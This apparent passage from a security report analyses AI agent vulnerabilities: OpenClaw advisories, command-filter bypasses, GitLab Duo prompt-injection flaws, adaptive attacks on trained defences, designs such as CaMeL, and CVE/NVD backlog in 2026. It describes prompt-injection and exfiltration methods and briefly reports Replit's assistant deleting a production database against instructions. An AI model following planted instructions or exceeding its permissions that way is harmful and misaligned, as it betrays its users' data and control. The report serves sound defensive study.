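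The researchers classified the flaws by the part of OpenClaw that an attacker can reach, such as the gateway or the sandbox, and by the stage of the attack, from first access to final damage. They took five of the six stages from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics, and added one called context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model treats as true without running any code. For some advisories, they also compared the code before and after the patch to identify the cause of the flaw.

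| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 46 | 24.2% |
| Gateway | Authenticates and routes connections | 40 | 21.1% |
| Messaging channels | Receive messages from services such as Slack | 35 | 18.4% |
| Files and processes | Read, write and start things on the host | 30 | 15.8% |
| Sandbox | Confines tools to a container | 17 | 8.9% |
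| Browser tools | Operate a web browser | 10 | 5.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Add abilities written by others | 7 | 3.7% |
| Agent's context | Holds what the model reads | 5 | 2.6% |

Only five advisories concern the agent's context, or six by another count in the same paper. This low count doesn't show that prompt injection is a small part of OpenClaw's risk, because OpenClaw's policy at the time excluded reports of it. The advisories mostly cover what happens after an injection succeeds. A flaw in the command policy, for example, is more serious if a stranger's text can lead the model to exploit it.

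One of the paper's main findings is that separate flaws in the gateway could combine into a complete attack. An agent's tool call could specify the address of a gateway to contact, and if the address was an attacker's, OpenClaw would connect and send its login token there. The attacker could then log in with the token, change the list of approved commands and run programs on the owner's machine. The project rated each of these flaws moderate or high, so an owner who fixed only critical flaws would have fixed none of them. Patching any flaw essential to this particular attack stops it, so updates for moderate flaws are worth installing too.

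The second finding concerns the list of approved commands. OpenClaw tried to predict what a command would do from its text, but the operating system does not always interpret the text in the same way. Between 22 and 24 February the maintainers fixed three bypasses of the list. One used a command continued on another line, another used a program containing many smaller programs, and the last used a shortened form of a forbidden option. *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* gives the last a score of 9.9, the highest of the CVE records it listed in March. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest OpenClaw could avoid the problem by starting approved programs directly, without passing the text through a shell.

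The third finding is about skills, which are folders of instructions that OpenClaw adds to the agent's context. Someone published a skill on the project's public registry and described it as a source of financial data, but it had no such function. Its instructions required the user to first install a helper program, which was malware. The agent would pass on this requirement, and the user would run the program. The command policy never applied, because the agent itself had not run anything.

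This attack did not bypass any boundary that OpenClaw enforces. OpenClaw's policy also excludes malicious behaviour by a plugin that the owner chose to install, unless the report shows a bypass. A CVE ID for OpenClaw would not have helped much, since owners needed to remove the skill and updating OpenClaw would not have done that. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the registry review and sign skills, so that OpenClaw can check what it has installed.

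The patches show how the same mistakes recurred. Owners can restrict an agent to a list of people on each messaging service. In 13 of the advisories, OpenClaw recognised those people by a name that users can change, so a stranger could take the name of someone on the list. Programmers had made this mistake separately for Telegram, Discord, Nextcloud Talk and several other services. The Telegram code had an automated test to confirm that matching by username worked. The fix reversed the test's expected result, so it now confirms that OpenClaw blocks a message when only the sender's username matches.

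Most of these repairs only removed code, but the sandbox patch added 691 lines and removed six. OpenClaw had passed its settings to the container software Docker without checking them, so the sandbox's strength depended on Docker's defaults. In effect, the maintainers had to build a boundary already promised in the documentation.

The researchers conclude that each part of OpenClaw had its own rules for what to trust, and that no common check covered the whole path from the model's tool call to the command on the host. Fixing one part therefore did little for the others. Later flaws support this conclusion. A February patch began labeling messages between agents, but the April advisories reported other kinds of text with the wrong label. According to the Nixpkgs security tracker, versions before 2026.5.7 again accepted changeable display names on Discord. Version 2026.5.18 added a missing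 check on the origin of events from paired devices, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55348 · Npm · Openclaw*.

The CVE Program's counting rule suits these flaws well enough, because a developer can fix the Telegram check without touching the Discord one. But the total partly reflects how many copies of a mistake OpenClaw contained. Thirteen IDs for flaws involving changeable names are not necessarily worse for an owner than one flaw in a shared check, which could affect every messaging service at once.

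In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) reached a similar conclusion from different material. They studied 180 security issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository and 162 Reddit posts, and found 521 instances of 59 types of weakness. The most common involved access control, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution. The researchers did not test whether each flaw was exploitable, so the figures count what people reported. The Reddit posts include faults that no advisory would cover. One owner, for example, described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox and unencrypted credentials, and updating OpenClaw would not necessarily have corrected any of them.

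### Advisories without CVE IDs

A project on GitHub can publish an advisory on its own, but it needs a CNA to assign a CVE ID. In early March, the security company VulnCheck counted 170 OpenClaw advisories without CVE IDs. It told other CNAs that it intended to assess them all, using an informal signal called "DIBS" that normally applies to one vulnerability. MITRE, which oversees VulnCheck in the CVE Program, objected that having many advisories from one supplier did not justify using the signal for the whole supplier. VulnCheck withdrew the request.

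VulnCheck had also contacted two of OpenClaw's maintainers. One did not reply, and the other wrote, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." That answer is understandable, since the maintainer had hundreds of reports to handle. The advisories were already public and listed the fixed versions, so an owner who read them would learn little more from a CVE Record.

Gooding reports that others in the security community also questioned the need for CVE IDs. Alexandre Dulaunoy of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, argued that people should use several sources instead of depending on a central one. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore agreed that this might be the future, but said many organisations still ignore any flaw without a CVE ID. Bressers is right about the present, since a company whose scanner reads only CVE data would have missed about two-thirds of OpenClaw's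 advisories in March.

GitHub alerts projects that depend on a vulnerable package only after its staff have reviewed the advisory. Gooding cites a 2026 study of more than 288,000 advisories that found only about 8% had been reviewed. GitHub's staff had reviewed both of the advisories described above.

The number of CVE records grew quickly even without the bulk request. The security engineer Jerry Gamblin built a tracker that compares OpenClaw's advisories with CVE records every hour. On 11 March it listed 81 published records, more than half of them from 5 March alone. One public database had 244 by early April. vuln.today's *Openclaw* lists 551, and another count, which includes companion products, has reached 680. By that count, none are in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

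The number of advisories that still lack an ID is less certain. VulnCheck's March count of 170 seems to be the last clear figure, but CNAs have since assigned IDs to some of those advisories and the project has published new ones. In about May, GitHub's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* still listed no known CVE ID for the flaw in background output. The scheduled-job flaw, which the maintainers considered less serious, had one by then, so an organisation that filters by CVE ID would have seen only that one of the two.

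VulnCheck has assigned many of the IDs, including the one in GCVE (2026) for a flaw in how OpenClaw unpacked archives. It could do this without a request from the maintainers because a CNA's scope can include other people's software. Some flaws came through other routes, such as the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports from researchers and published its own advisory for a flaw that let a logged-in attacker read files. Because several organisations write the records, product names vary. CVE-2026-24763 lists the product as "clawdbot", so a search for "openclaw" in the product field would miss it.

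### Installations that owners have not updated

An advisory or a CVE ID helps only if the owner installs the update, and nobody seems to have measured how many OpenClaw installations run old versions. The closest figures are in *ASTELD* (2026), which reports more than 500,000 installations reachable from the internet. More than 30,000 of these had significant security risks, and attackers could take over more than 15,000 through known flaws.

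Fifteen thousand is about 3% of the exposed installations, but the other 97% were not necessarily up to date. An old version may have flaws that do not allow a complete takeover, or that an internet scan cannot detect. ASTELD also takes these figures from other trackers, and they exclude installations that are not exposed. The owners of those installations may be more careful, since the project advises against public exposure, but they can still run old versions. An attacker does not need to reach the gateway directly if the agent reads the attacker's email or web page.

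Updating also leaves the owner's settings in place, so a fully patched OpenClaw may still run the model's commands without approval.

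## Tests of filters and trained defences: why patches do not close the class

A patch for an agent runtime can repair a boundary in code, improve a filter, or make the model less likely to follow planted text. A vendor can call any of these a fix, and the CVE Record lists a fixed version the same way for each. But each needs a different test, and only a test of a code boundary gives a clear yes or no.

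### What a passed test shows

OpenClaw's rule that the agent may change only a few harmless settings is a boundary. A programmer can test it without the model by sending the gateway a forbidden change and checking that the gateway refuses it. The result will be the same every time, and an automated test can warn the maintainers if a later version breaks the rule. However, the test covers only the tool that changes settings.

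A filter examines text and predicts whether it is harmful. Some filters look for planted instructions in what the agent reads, and others look for dangerous commands in what the model proposes. A tester can run a set of harmful examples through a filter and count how many it misses. Even if it catches them all, an attacker can write something that isn't in the set. Under the CVE rules, CNAs should not treat an ordinary miss by a detection technique as a vulnerability, because such techniques are expected to miss some cases.

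Training and extra instructions change how often the model obeys planted text. Because the model samples its output, a test can only measure how often one set of attacks succeeds against one model in one runtime. If each attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after 300 failed attacks a tester can be fairly confident only that the success rate is below 1%. The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but attackers have an incentive to use different ones.

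### Command filters in open-source agents

Adversa AI's June 2026 survey, *GuardFall*, covers eleven popular open-source agents that can run shell commands on their users' machines. In ten of them, planted text could become a harmful command.

For each agent, the researchers copied the code, found the part that checks commands and fed it test cases directly. They then ran complete agents in an isolated folder, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. They planted instructions in material a coding agent normally reads, such as project documentation, and checked whether a marker file had changed.

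The ten-out-of-eleven figure covers more than filters, because only five of the ten agents had one. The filters in Hermes, opencode and Goose stopped almost nothing. All 16 test commands got past opencode's filter, and 22 of 23 got past Goose's. The other two filters did better. Roo-Code's let through 4 of 18 commands, and Cline's let through 2 of 13 in its stricter mode. Aider, Plandex and Open Interpreter had no filter by default and relied on the user to approve commands. OpenHands and SWE-agent ran commands in a disposable container, which protected the user's machine unless the user chose a documented option to run without it.

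The weak filters failed because they checked a command's text before the shell rewrote and ran it. A command can therefore pass the filter and become harmful afterwards. Adding more forbidden patterns doesn't help much, because the filter still checks the text too early. Hermes had about 30 patterns and failed in every category of test. OpenClaw's list of approved commands had the same problem.

The eleventh agent, Continue, interprets a command much as the shell would before judging it, and asks the user when it cannot determine what the shell would run. It automatically approved none of the 21 test commands. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce the design in two days, although some harmful commands would still get past it.

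Continue's design shows that a command filter can come close to being a boundary. The shell follows fixed rules, so a filter can reproduce them. Nobody has similar rules for how a language model will respond to English text. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. A vendor may therefore be able to show that a better command filter makes real progress towards closing a flaw, but can only show that a better filter for planted text catches more examples.

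Continue's caution also means that it interrupts users to confirm many harmless commands. The command-line version has an automatic mode for people who don't want these interruptions. In that mode, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run, and a fixed list of forbidden commands stopped the other six. Adversa AI acknowledges this conflict between safety and convenience and does not claim to have resolved it.

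According to SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks*, these attacks work only if the model proposes the command and the agent is running without approval or outside its container. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused a plain request to run a destructive command, but it proposed the same command when the planted text made it look like a routine build step. Adversa AI does not report how often this happened, so its results show which filters fail but not how likely an attack is to succeed.

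### Four GitLab flaws in 20 months

Prompt injection can come back when a filter fails after a patch, and GitLab's records show another way. GitLab is a software development platform whose AI features, called Duo, read comments, issues and proposed code changes written by other users.

In March 2024, *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024) reported that an attacker could hide instructions in a comment on a public issue. When another user asked Duo Chat about that issue, the chat could produce a harmless-looking link that contained text from a private issue. If the user clicked the link, the attacker received the text. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2024-3303*, appeared in February 2025 and classifies the flaw as CWE-1427, the type for prompt injection.

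GitLab's flaw in assembling AI conversations, described earlier, has the same classification. Its record, CVE-2026-96893, appeared in October 2026, 20 months after the first, with at least two similar flaws in between.

| CVE ID | Patched | Affected from | Fixed in (newest branch) | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3303 | February 2025 | 16.0 | 17.8.2 | Read a private issue through Duo Chat |
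| CVE-2025-6945 | November 2025 | 17.9 | 18.5.2 | Read confidential issues through an AI review |
| CVE-2026-15077 | July 2026 | 19.1 | 19.2.1 | Read other projects' data through an AI code review |
| CVE-2026-96893 | October 2026 | 19.1 | 19.4.2 | Run commands in another user's name |

The first and last flaws probably do not share a fault in the code. The last flaw's record on the Common Weakness Enumeration list gives 19.1 as the first affected version and marks earlier versions as unaffected. If GitLab's repair of Duo Chat had failed, that record should also cover versions 17.8.2 to 19.0. More likely, GitLab introduced the last flaw with new code. GitLab has not yet published the details, but GitLab (2026) says it normally does so 90 days after a patch, which would be in January 2027.

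The flaws share a general cause, which is that each feature gives a model text from someone the user may have no reason to trust. GitLab can fix one feature and create the same risk in the next. A customer who installed version 19.2.1 in July to fix the code review flaw was still exposed to CVE-2026-96893, which GitLab did not patch until October.

Other kinds of flaw also recur. The GitLab release that fixed the July flaw also fixed a case of cross-site scripting, a common web flaw that lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser, and GitLab (2025) lists another case alongside CVE-2025-6945. Developers have known how to prevent cross-site scripting for many years but still sometimes forget to. The GitLab records alone therefore do not show that prompt injection is harder to patch than older flaws.

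joaxcar's report is better evidence on that point, because it separates two problems in Duo Chat. The chat followed instructions in a comment, which joaxcar thought GitLab would probably struggle to prevent, and it displayed links to any website, which GitLab could easily change. The report suggests blocking links, allowing only approved sites, or warning users before they leave GitLab. Any of these would stop or hinder the theft while leaving the chat as easy to manipulate as before. The public report doesn't record which repair GitLab chose.

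The records are also hard to find as a group. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists that flaw as CWE-77 (ordinary command injection) in *CVE-2025-6945* (2025), so a search for CWE-1427 misses it, just as it misses EchoLeak.

### Trained defences and attackers who adapt

Developers can also try to make the model itself resist planted instructions, through training, markers around outside text or reminders in the prompt. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

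The difference came largely from how Nasr and colleagues attacked. Developers often test a defence with a fixed set of attacks that predate it. Nasr and colleagues instead had programs propose an attack, observe how the defended system responded, revise the attack and try again. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand, and participants found a successful attack in every case it covered.

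Those conditions favour the attacker. Someone who emails planted text to a stranger's assistant usually gets no reply showing how close the attack came, and a vendor may notice thousands of attempts. But attackers can often install an open-source agent or subscribe to a commercial assistant, refine an attack on their own copy and then send the finished version to a victim. A defence that works only against attackers who haven't practised is therefore of limited use for widely available products.

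The tests used older models, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist these attacks better. In November 2025, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test built by the security company Gray Swan. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases when the attacker had ten attempts, and in 63.0% when the attacker had 100. Other leading models of that time did worse. By comparison, joaxcar's injections against Duo Chat in March 2024 worked about one time in three.

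Opus 4.5 is also an old model, so its results are not a guide to the risk from today's products. Adversa AI's 2026 tests show that Sonnet 4.6 could still follow an attacker's instruction that looked like routine work, but customers cannot calculate an attack success rate from them. To compare current products, customers need results for the exact model and runtime, including results for repeated attacks.

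### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

If each attempt has the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts. If the vendor cuts the success rate to 0.1%, 100 attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a large improvement in the model may only force attackers to send more.

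Real attempts are rarely independent, which can make the formula's predictions too high. From Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate of 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, fairly close to the measured 33.6%, but 99% for 100 attempts, far above the measured 63.0%. A likely reason is that an average rate combines easy targets with hard ones. If one agent in 100 always obeyed a certain attack and the rest never did, the average would be 1%, but repeating the attack on the same agent would never change the result.

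An attacker who learns from failures can also do better than the formula predicts, because each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last. So the formula roughly shows how quickly a small risk can grow, but it cannot replace a test with repeated attempts.

Limiting how many attempts an attacker gets may also reduce the risk. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and may cause failed calls while doing so. A team that responds to those failures might stop the attacker before an attempt succeeds. This doesn't help if the attacker has done all the refining elsewhere.

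### How SQL injection became rare

SQL injection also outlasted many patches, because repairing one unsafe database query left every other unsafe query in place. According to David C, it has existed for nearly 30 years, attacks peaked around 2010, and it is now rare on websites. The decline came after a decade of breaches, once better tools and defaults had made safe queries the usual practice.

Patches did not close SQL injection as a class, because each patch repairs only one product or feature. The same is true of patches for prompt injection. But database developers also had a complete repair, the parameterised query, which they could build into the tools that everyone used, while agent developers have only partial repairs. David C therefore says that comparing the two can be dangerous, because a security team that expects an equivalent of the parameterised query may accept a product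 that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He advises buyers to prefer vendors that can explain how their products reduce the risk.

He also fears that prompt injection will follow the first half of the same history. Companies would put a new technology into most of their applications before designing for its main weakness, and a wave of breaches would follow.

There is some evidence that this has started. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, last year's edition of OWASP's report on agent security listed plausible threats, while the June 2026 edition cites CVEs, vendor advisories or breach reports for nearly every kind of risk. OWASP connects prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of risks for agents. Of the 53 agent projects it tracks, 28 are coding agents and seven release updates at least once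 a day. At that pace, a test result may apply to a version that the developer has already replaced.

The article's examples only partly support its headline. Two of its main cases are a malicious MCP server that copied users' data and a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package many agents use to reach language models. Both attacks ran ordinary malicious code and did not need to manipulate a model. OWASP ranked prompt injection first in an August 2026 list of risks for language model applications, although SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* notes relatively few recorded incidents. The low number may partly reflect poor detection, since victims of an attack like EchoLeak would see little sign of it. But the ranking is a judgement about danger, and the incidents recorded so far are not enough to show how often real attackers use prompt injection.

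### Separating the plan from the data

A runtime can be secure even if its model is not, because developers can arrange the system so that planted text never reaches the part that decides what to do.

In 2023, Willison proposed an early version with two models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees outside text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code passes results between the models, and the privileged model refers to those results only by name, such as "summary 1", without reading them.

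This still lets an attacker interfere with the data. In the earlier example, a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. If the quarantined model has to look up Alice's address in meeting notes, text planted in the notes could make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model would then follow the user's plan but send the report to the attacker.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this problem with CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before the system reads any outside text. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a security policy. For the quarterly report, the policy might allow the agent to send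 the file only to people who already have access to it. The interpreter would then refuse to send the file to the attacker's address or ask the user first.

CaMeL enforces its guarantee in the interpreter, so rewording the planted text cannot defeat it. The text cannot add a step to the program, and a value from an untrusted source cannot go anywhere the policy forbids. Testers can check these properties as they would any other boundary.

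Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents. The agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% with no defence, and it typically used nearly three times as many tokens with CaMeL. That seems a reasonable trade-off for an agent that handles confidential files. The harder problem is that somebody has to write the policies. A strict policy will also interrupt the user often, which brings back the problem of careless approvals.

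CaMeL works best when the user's request contains enough information to plan the work. If the user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in a colleague's email, the agent has to take its plan from the email. The design also cannot protect a judgement about the text itself. David C describes a recruiter's model that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve them for an interview. The quarantined model would read that sentence and could return a false score without breaking any rule about where data may go.

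Some of these ideas have reached commercial products in a weaker form. In December 2025, Google announced a check for the agent in its Chrome browser. A second model compares each proposed action with the user's goal without seeing the web pages. Google said that CaMeL and the two-model design partly inspired the check. The second model is much harder to attack because it does not see the pages, but the check still depends on a model's judgement, so it does not provide CaMeL's guarantee. Poireault reports that at a conference in June 2026, Fogel was still advising companies to rely on monitoring and containment until models and runtimes could firmly separate privileges.

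### Taking away one capability

A company can also reduce the risk without redesigning the runtime. The Copilot attacks combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of them prevents that kind of theft. In Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review, the credentials would have been the easiest of the three to remove, since a review tool has to read titles and post comments.

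Meta turned this into a rule in October 2025. Under its Agents Rule of Two, an agent may have at most two of the three properties in a session unless a person supervises it. Meta defines the last property more broadly than Willison does, to include changing things, such as deleting files. Help Net Security reports that these two ideas dominate practitioners' thinking about agent design.

Limits on what an agent can access or do are popular partly because a company can apply them with permissions it already controls. If the agent cannot reach any private data, rewording an injected prompt will not help an attacker steal it. But many people use an assistant because it can read untrusted content, access private data and communicate with others. An email assistant is much less useful if it cannot read messages from strangers, see the mailbox or send replies.

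David C cites a stricter principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A company's agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. This rule is easier to apply to new cases than a count of properties, but more restrictive, since the company would not let a stranger search its files.

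Neither Willison's idea nor Meta's rule guarantees complete protection. Fogel called them helpful heuristics and said researchers had already shown attacks that need only two of the properties. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files could destroy a project without touching private data or contacting anyone. An attack on the CV scorer needs even fewer properties, because the attacker only wants a wrong answer.

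Human approval, the exception in Meta's rule, is also weaker in practice. Users of Continue can turn off its approval prompts, and Adversa AI notes that automated software pipelines commonly run agents without approval because nobody is there to give it. A company that relies on the exception should check that someone reads the approval requests.

Limits on capability also help when nobody is attacking. OWASP cites a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database after the user had told it to change nothing. An attacker could have used the same permissions to cause the same damage, so removing them would have protected the database from both error and attack.

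### Finding the capabilities an agent really has

To follow the Rule of Two, a company has to know what its agent can do, but it may not be able to learn this from the descriptions of the agent's tools. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two tools that each look harmless. One fetches news and stores the access token for the news service in memory that the tools share. The other saves the user's preferences by sending everything in that memory to a different service. Together they send the token to a service that should never have it, although this isn't in either tool's description.

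ACaM finds such combinations by analysing an agent's source code before anyone runs it. It maps the tools and the channels that carry data between them, such as files, network connections and shared memory. It labels the channels that contain secrets or outside text, then follows the data from one tool to the next. A language model helps determine what the code means, such as whether a condition checks a user's privileges, but it cannot overrule facts established by the code analysis. On 24 agents that the researchers had labelled by hand, ACaM scored 0.983 out of 1 for accuracy in identifying capabilities, compared with 0.814 for language models working alone. It took about a minute per agent and cost less than a dollar.

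The researchers then applied ACaM to 43 real agents from public GitHub repositories. They found 1,692 paths by which outside text could reach the model through a tool, an average of 39 per agent. These made up 88% of all the paths the program reported. The rest included 107 that could let an attacker run code and 16 that exposed credentials.

Each of the 1,692 paths shows that outside text can reach the model, but not that the model will obey it or that harm will follow. Another AI system checked most of the paths, and the researchers checked only the 123 most serious ones, the code and credential paths, by hand. ACaM ignores any cleaning of the text along the way because it cannot determine whether the cleaning is good enough. The total still shows how common the exposure is. Almost any agent that reads outside material will have such paths, and a developer cannot remove them all without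 defeating the agent's purpose.

Santra and colleagues built ten working attacks on nine of the agents to check whether the more serious findings were real. With a small model that had little safety training, nine attacks worked on the first attempt and the tenth worked later. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the crude versions, but all ten succeeded once the researchers rewrote them more subtly. They did not test larger models, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would respond. Two of the attacks would have worked with any model, because the agent ran code from a tampered file as it started up.

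The attacks also show that a patch can do the most good where the injected code runs. In one agent, five entry points led to the same unprotected Python interpreter. A developer who added a filter at one entry point would leave four open, and someone could reasonably ask for a new CVE ID for each. If the developer put the interpreter in a sandbox, attackers could still manipulate the model through all five, but their code could no longer reach the rest of the machine. DSPy, a framework for building AI applications, sandboxes its own interpreter in versions after 2.5, so a developer who updates it gets this protection without having to find every path to the interpreter.

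## The CVE Program and the National Vulnerability Database under load in 2026

Santra and colleagues found many paths by which outside text could reach an agent's model. Even if very few of them lead to CVE Records, those records enter a catalogue that is growing faster than its maintainers can handle. The CVE rules allow records for many agent flaws, but someone still has to check each report, write the record and supply the data that scanners need.

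### More than twice as many records as in 2025

The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 47,801 CVE Records for 2025 and 109,348 for 2026 up to 5 December. In November 2026, CNAs published 17,223 records, nearly six times as many as in November 2025. Other counts differ slightly. Cornelißen reports in *100.000 CVEs* (2026) that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for the year by 13 November, while the tracker CVE.ICU showed 97,664 the next morning.

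Forecasters had expected far fewer CVEs. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had forecast in February that the year's total would be 50,000, and that Jerry Gamblin, who built the OpenClaw tracker, expected 70,135. Accounts of FIRST's February figure differ. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) gives it as 43,757, while Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, gives a median of 59,427. FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 in June, but CNAs had passed even Gamblin's April figure by the end of September. Around the middle of November, they also passed a later forecast of 96,000, which appears in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026).

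Gamblin traced the excess in the first four months almost entirely to two organisations that had scaled up sharply. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed "a majority of what we're seeing" to researchers who use AI to search for flaws. No single company accounts for much of the increase. For example, VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a model that finds flaws.

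Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted more than 1,500 flaws in AI software between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). That is roughly 3% of the records in Epoch AI's data for those months. Half of the flaws were in frameworks for building and coordinating agents, such as Langflow and Flowise. The count probably misses many flaws in hosted assistants. The same researchers found that large cloud providers often fix AI-discovered flaws without requesting CVE IDs, according to IT Pro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

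Agent flaws therefore did not overload the system. More than 500 organisations can assign CVE IDs, so there is no shortage of IDs for these flaws. But the people who check reports and complete records are short of time, and they have to divide it between agent flaws and flaws in every other kind of software.

### NIST stops enriching every record

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped aiming to enrich every CVE Record in the NVD with the details that many scanners rely on (NIST, 2026). Its analysts had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen 263% since 2020 and were still growing. At the 2025 rate of about 3,500 records a month, the analysts could have enriched only a fifth of the records that CNAs published in November 2026.

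NIST now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), flaws in software that the US federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as a US executive order defines it, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). Critical software includes identity management systems, operating systems and web browsers. All other records still appear in the database, but NIST labels them lowest priority and does not schedule them for immediate enrichment. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, and NIST will schedule it as resources allow.

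NIST also stopped routinely scoring flaws that the CNA has already scored. It set aside the backlog of unenriched records from before March 2026. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) puts that backlog at about 29,000 records. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

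NIST accepts that a low-priority flaw may seriously affect the systems that contain it, but argues that such flaws generally pose less systemic risk. Prioritizing on this basis is a reasonable way to ration analysts' time. But a coding agent does not obviously belong to any of the critical categories, even though it may hold the same credentials as an administrator's tools.

### An agent flaw in the new process

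In August, after the new policy took effect, Amazon published a good record for CVE-2026-78379, a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, its package of tools for building agents. The flaw would probably still get low priority unless federal agencies use the package or CISA adds the flaw to KEV.

Amazon had already supplied a severity score, a weakness type and a clear range of affected versions, so customers lose little there. But a scanner may still lack the product's standard name from Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), the scheme the NVD uses to give each product a fixed, machine-readable name. If neither Amazon nor an NVD analyst adds that name, a scanner that relies on it cannot match an installed copy of the package to the record. The scanner then produces no alert, and the customer may assume the package is safe.

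The scanner's vendor can get around this by writing its own check for the flaw, or by using a database that identifies packages by their names in public registries. At the CVE Program's forum in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended a similar method based on package URLs, which identify a package by its source and its name there (CVE Program). This should work well for agents that developers install from a registry, but it doesn't help with a hosted assistant such as Copilot, because the customer has no package to identify.

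Customers lose more from the lack of NVD analysis when the original record is unclear. The Context7 record leaves doubt about whether version 2.1.3 was safe, which an NVD analyst might have resolved. An analyst might also have linked the OpenClaw record that uses the name "clawdbot" to the project's current name. Microsoft and the NVD scored EchoLeak differently, but for a similar new flaw, customers will now normally see only the vendor's score.

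CISA wants CNAs to supply better data from the start. It has published a white paper on moving the CVE Program from a "growth era" to a "quality era", with proposals on governance, participation, data systems and the content of records. Agent vendors are well placed to provide this data because they know which release changed a permission check. But Cian Heasley of the security company Acumen Cyber told IT Pro that the framework sets no deadlines, so little will change for scanners for now.

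### How many agent flaws scanners cover

In August 2026, the security company Expel was tracking more than 1,250 CVEs in products from 50 AI vendors. For ten of these products, it selected the CVEs with the most evidence of exploitation and checked whether the scanner vendors Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 had published an identifier for each.

| Product | CVEs Expel tracked | CVEs checked for coverage | Scanner coverage |
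|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, including Claude Code | 50 | 3 | 44% |
| OpenClaw | 102 | 3 | 44% |
| Flowise | 96 | 3 | 33% |
| Langflow | 121 | 6 | 100% |

Three CVEs and three scanners make nine possible matches, so 44% means Expel found four. One more would have raised the figure to 56%. Two of the three Claude flaws are the ones Check Point found in Claude Code.

Real coverage may be higher than these figures, because Expel counted only one family of Tenable's checks and Qualys shows most of its identifiers only to customers. But scanner vendors have the most reason to cover the flaws that Expel chose, so their coverage of the other 47 Claude CVEs may well be lower. Expel found 94% coverage for AI flaws in the KEV catalogue and concludes that publicity about attacks prompts vendors to write checks. If so, vendors may take a long time to write checks for coding agent flaws that get little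 publicity.

### Where reports get stuck

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's forum on 30 July. In a survey, participants identified triage, or deciding which reports describe real, new and important flaws, as the main bottleneck. Some were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many of these reports looked professional but were wrong, so readers could no longer dismiss bad ones at a glance. The organisers treated the survey as a trial, and much of the audience was people whose job is handling reports, so the results are better evidence of where the strain is than of how common it is.

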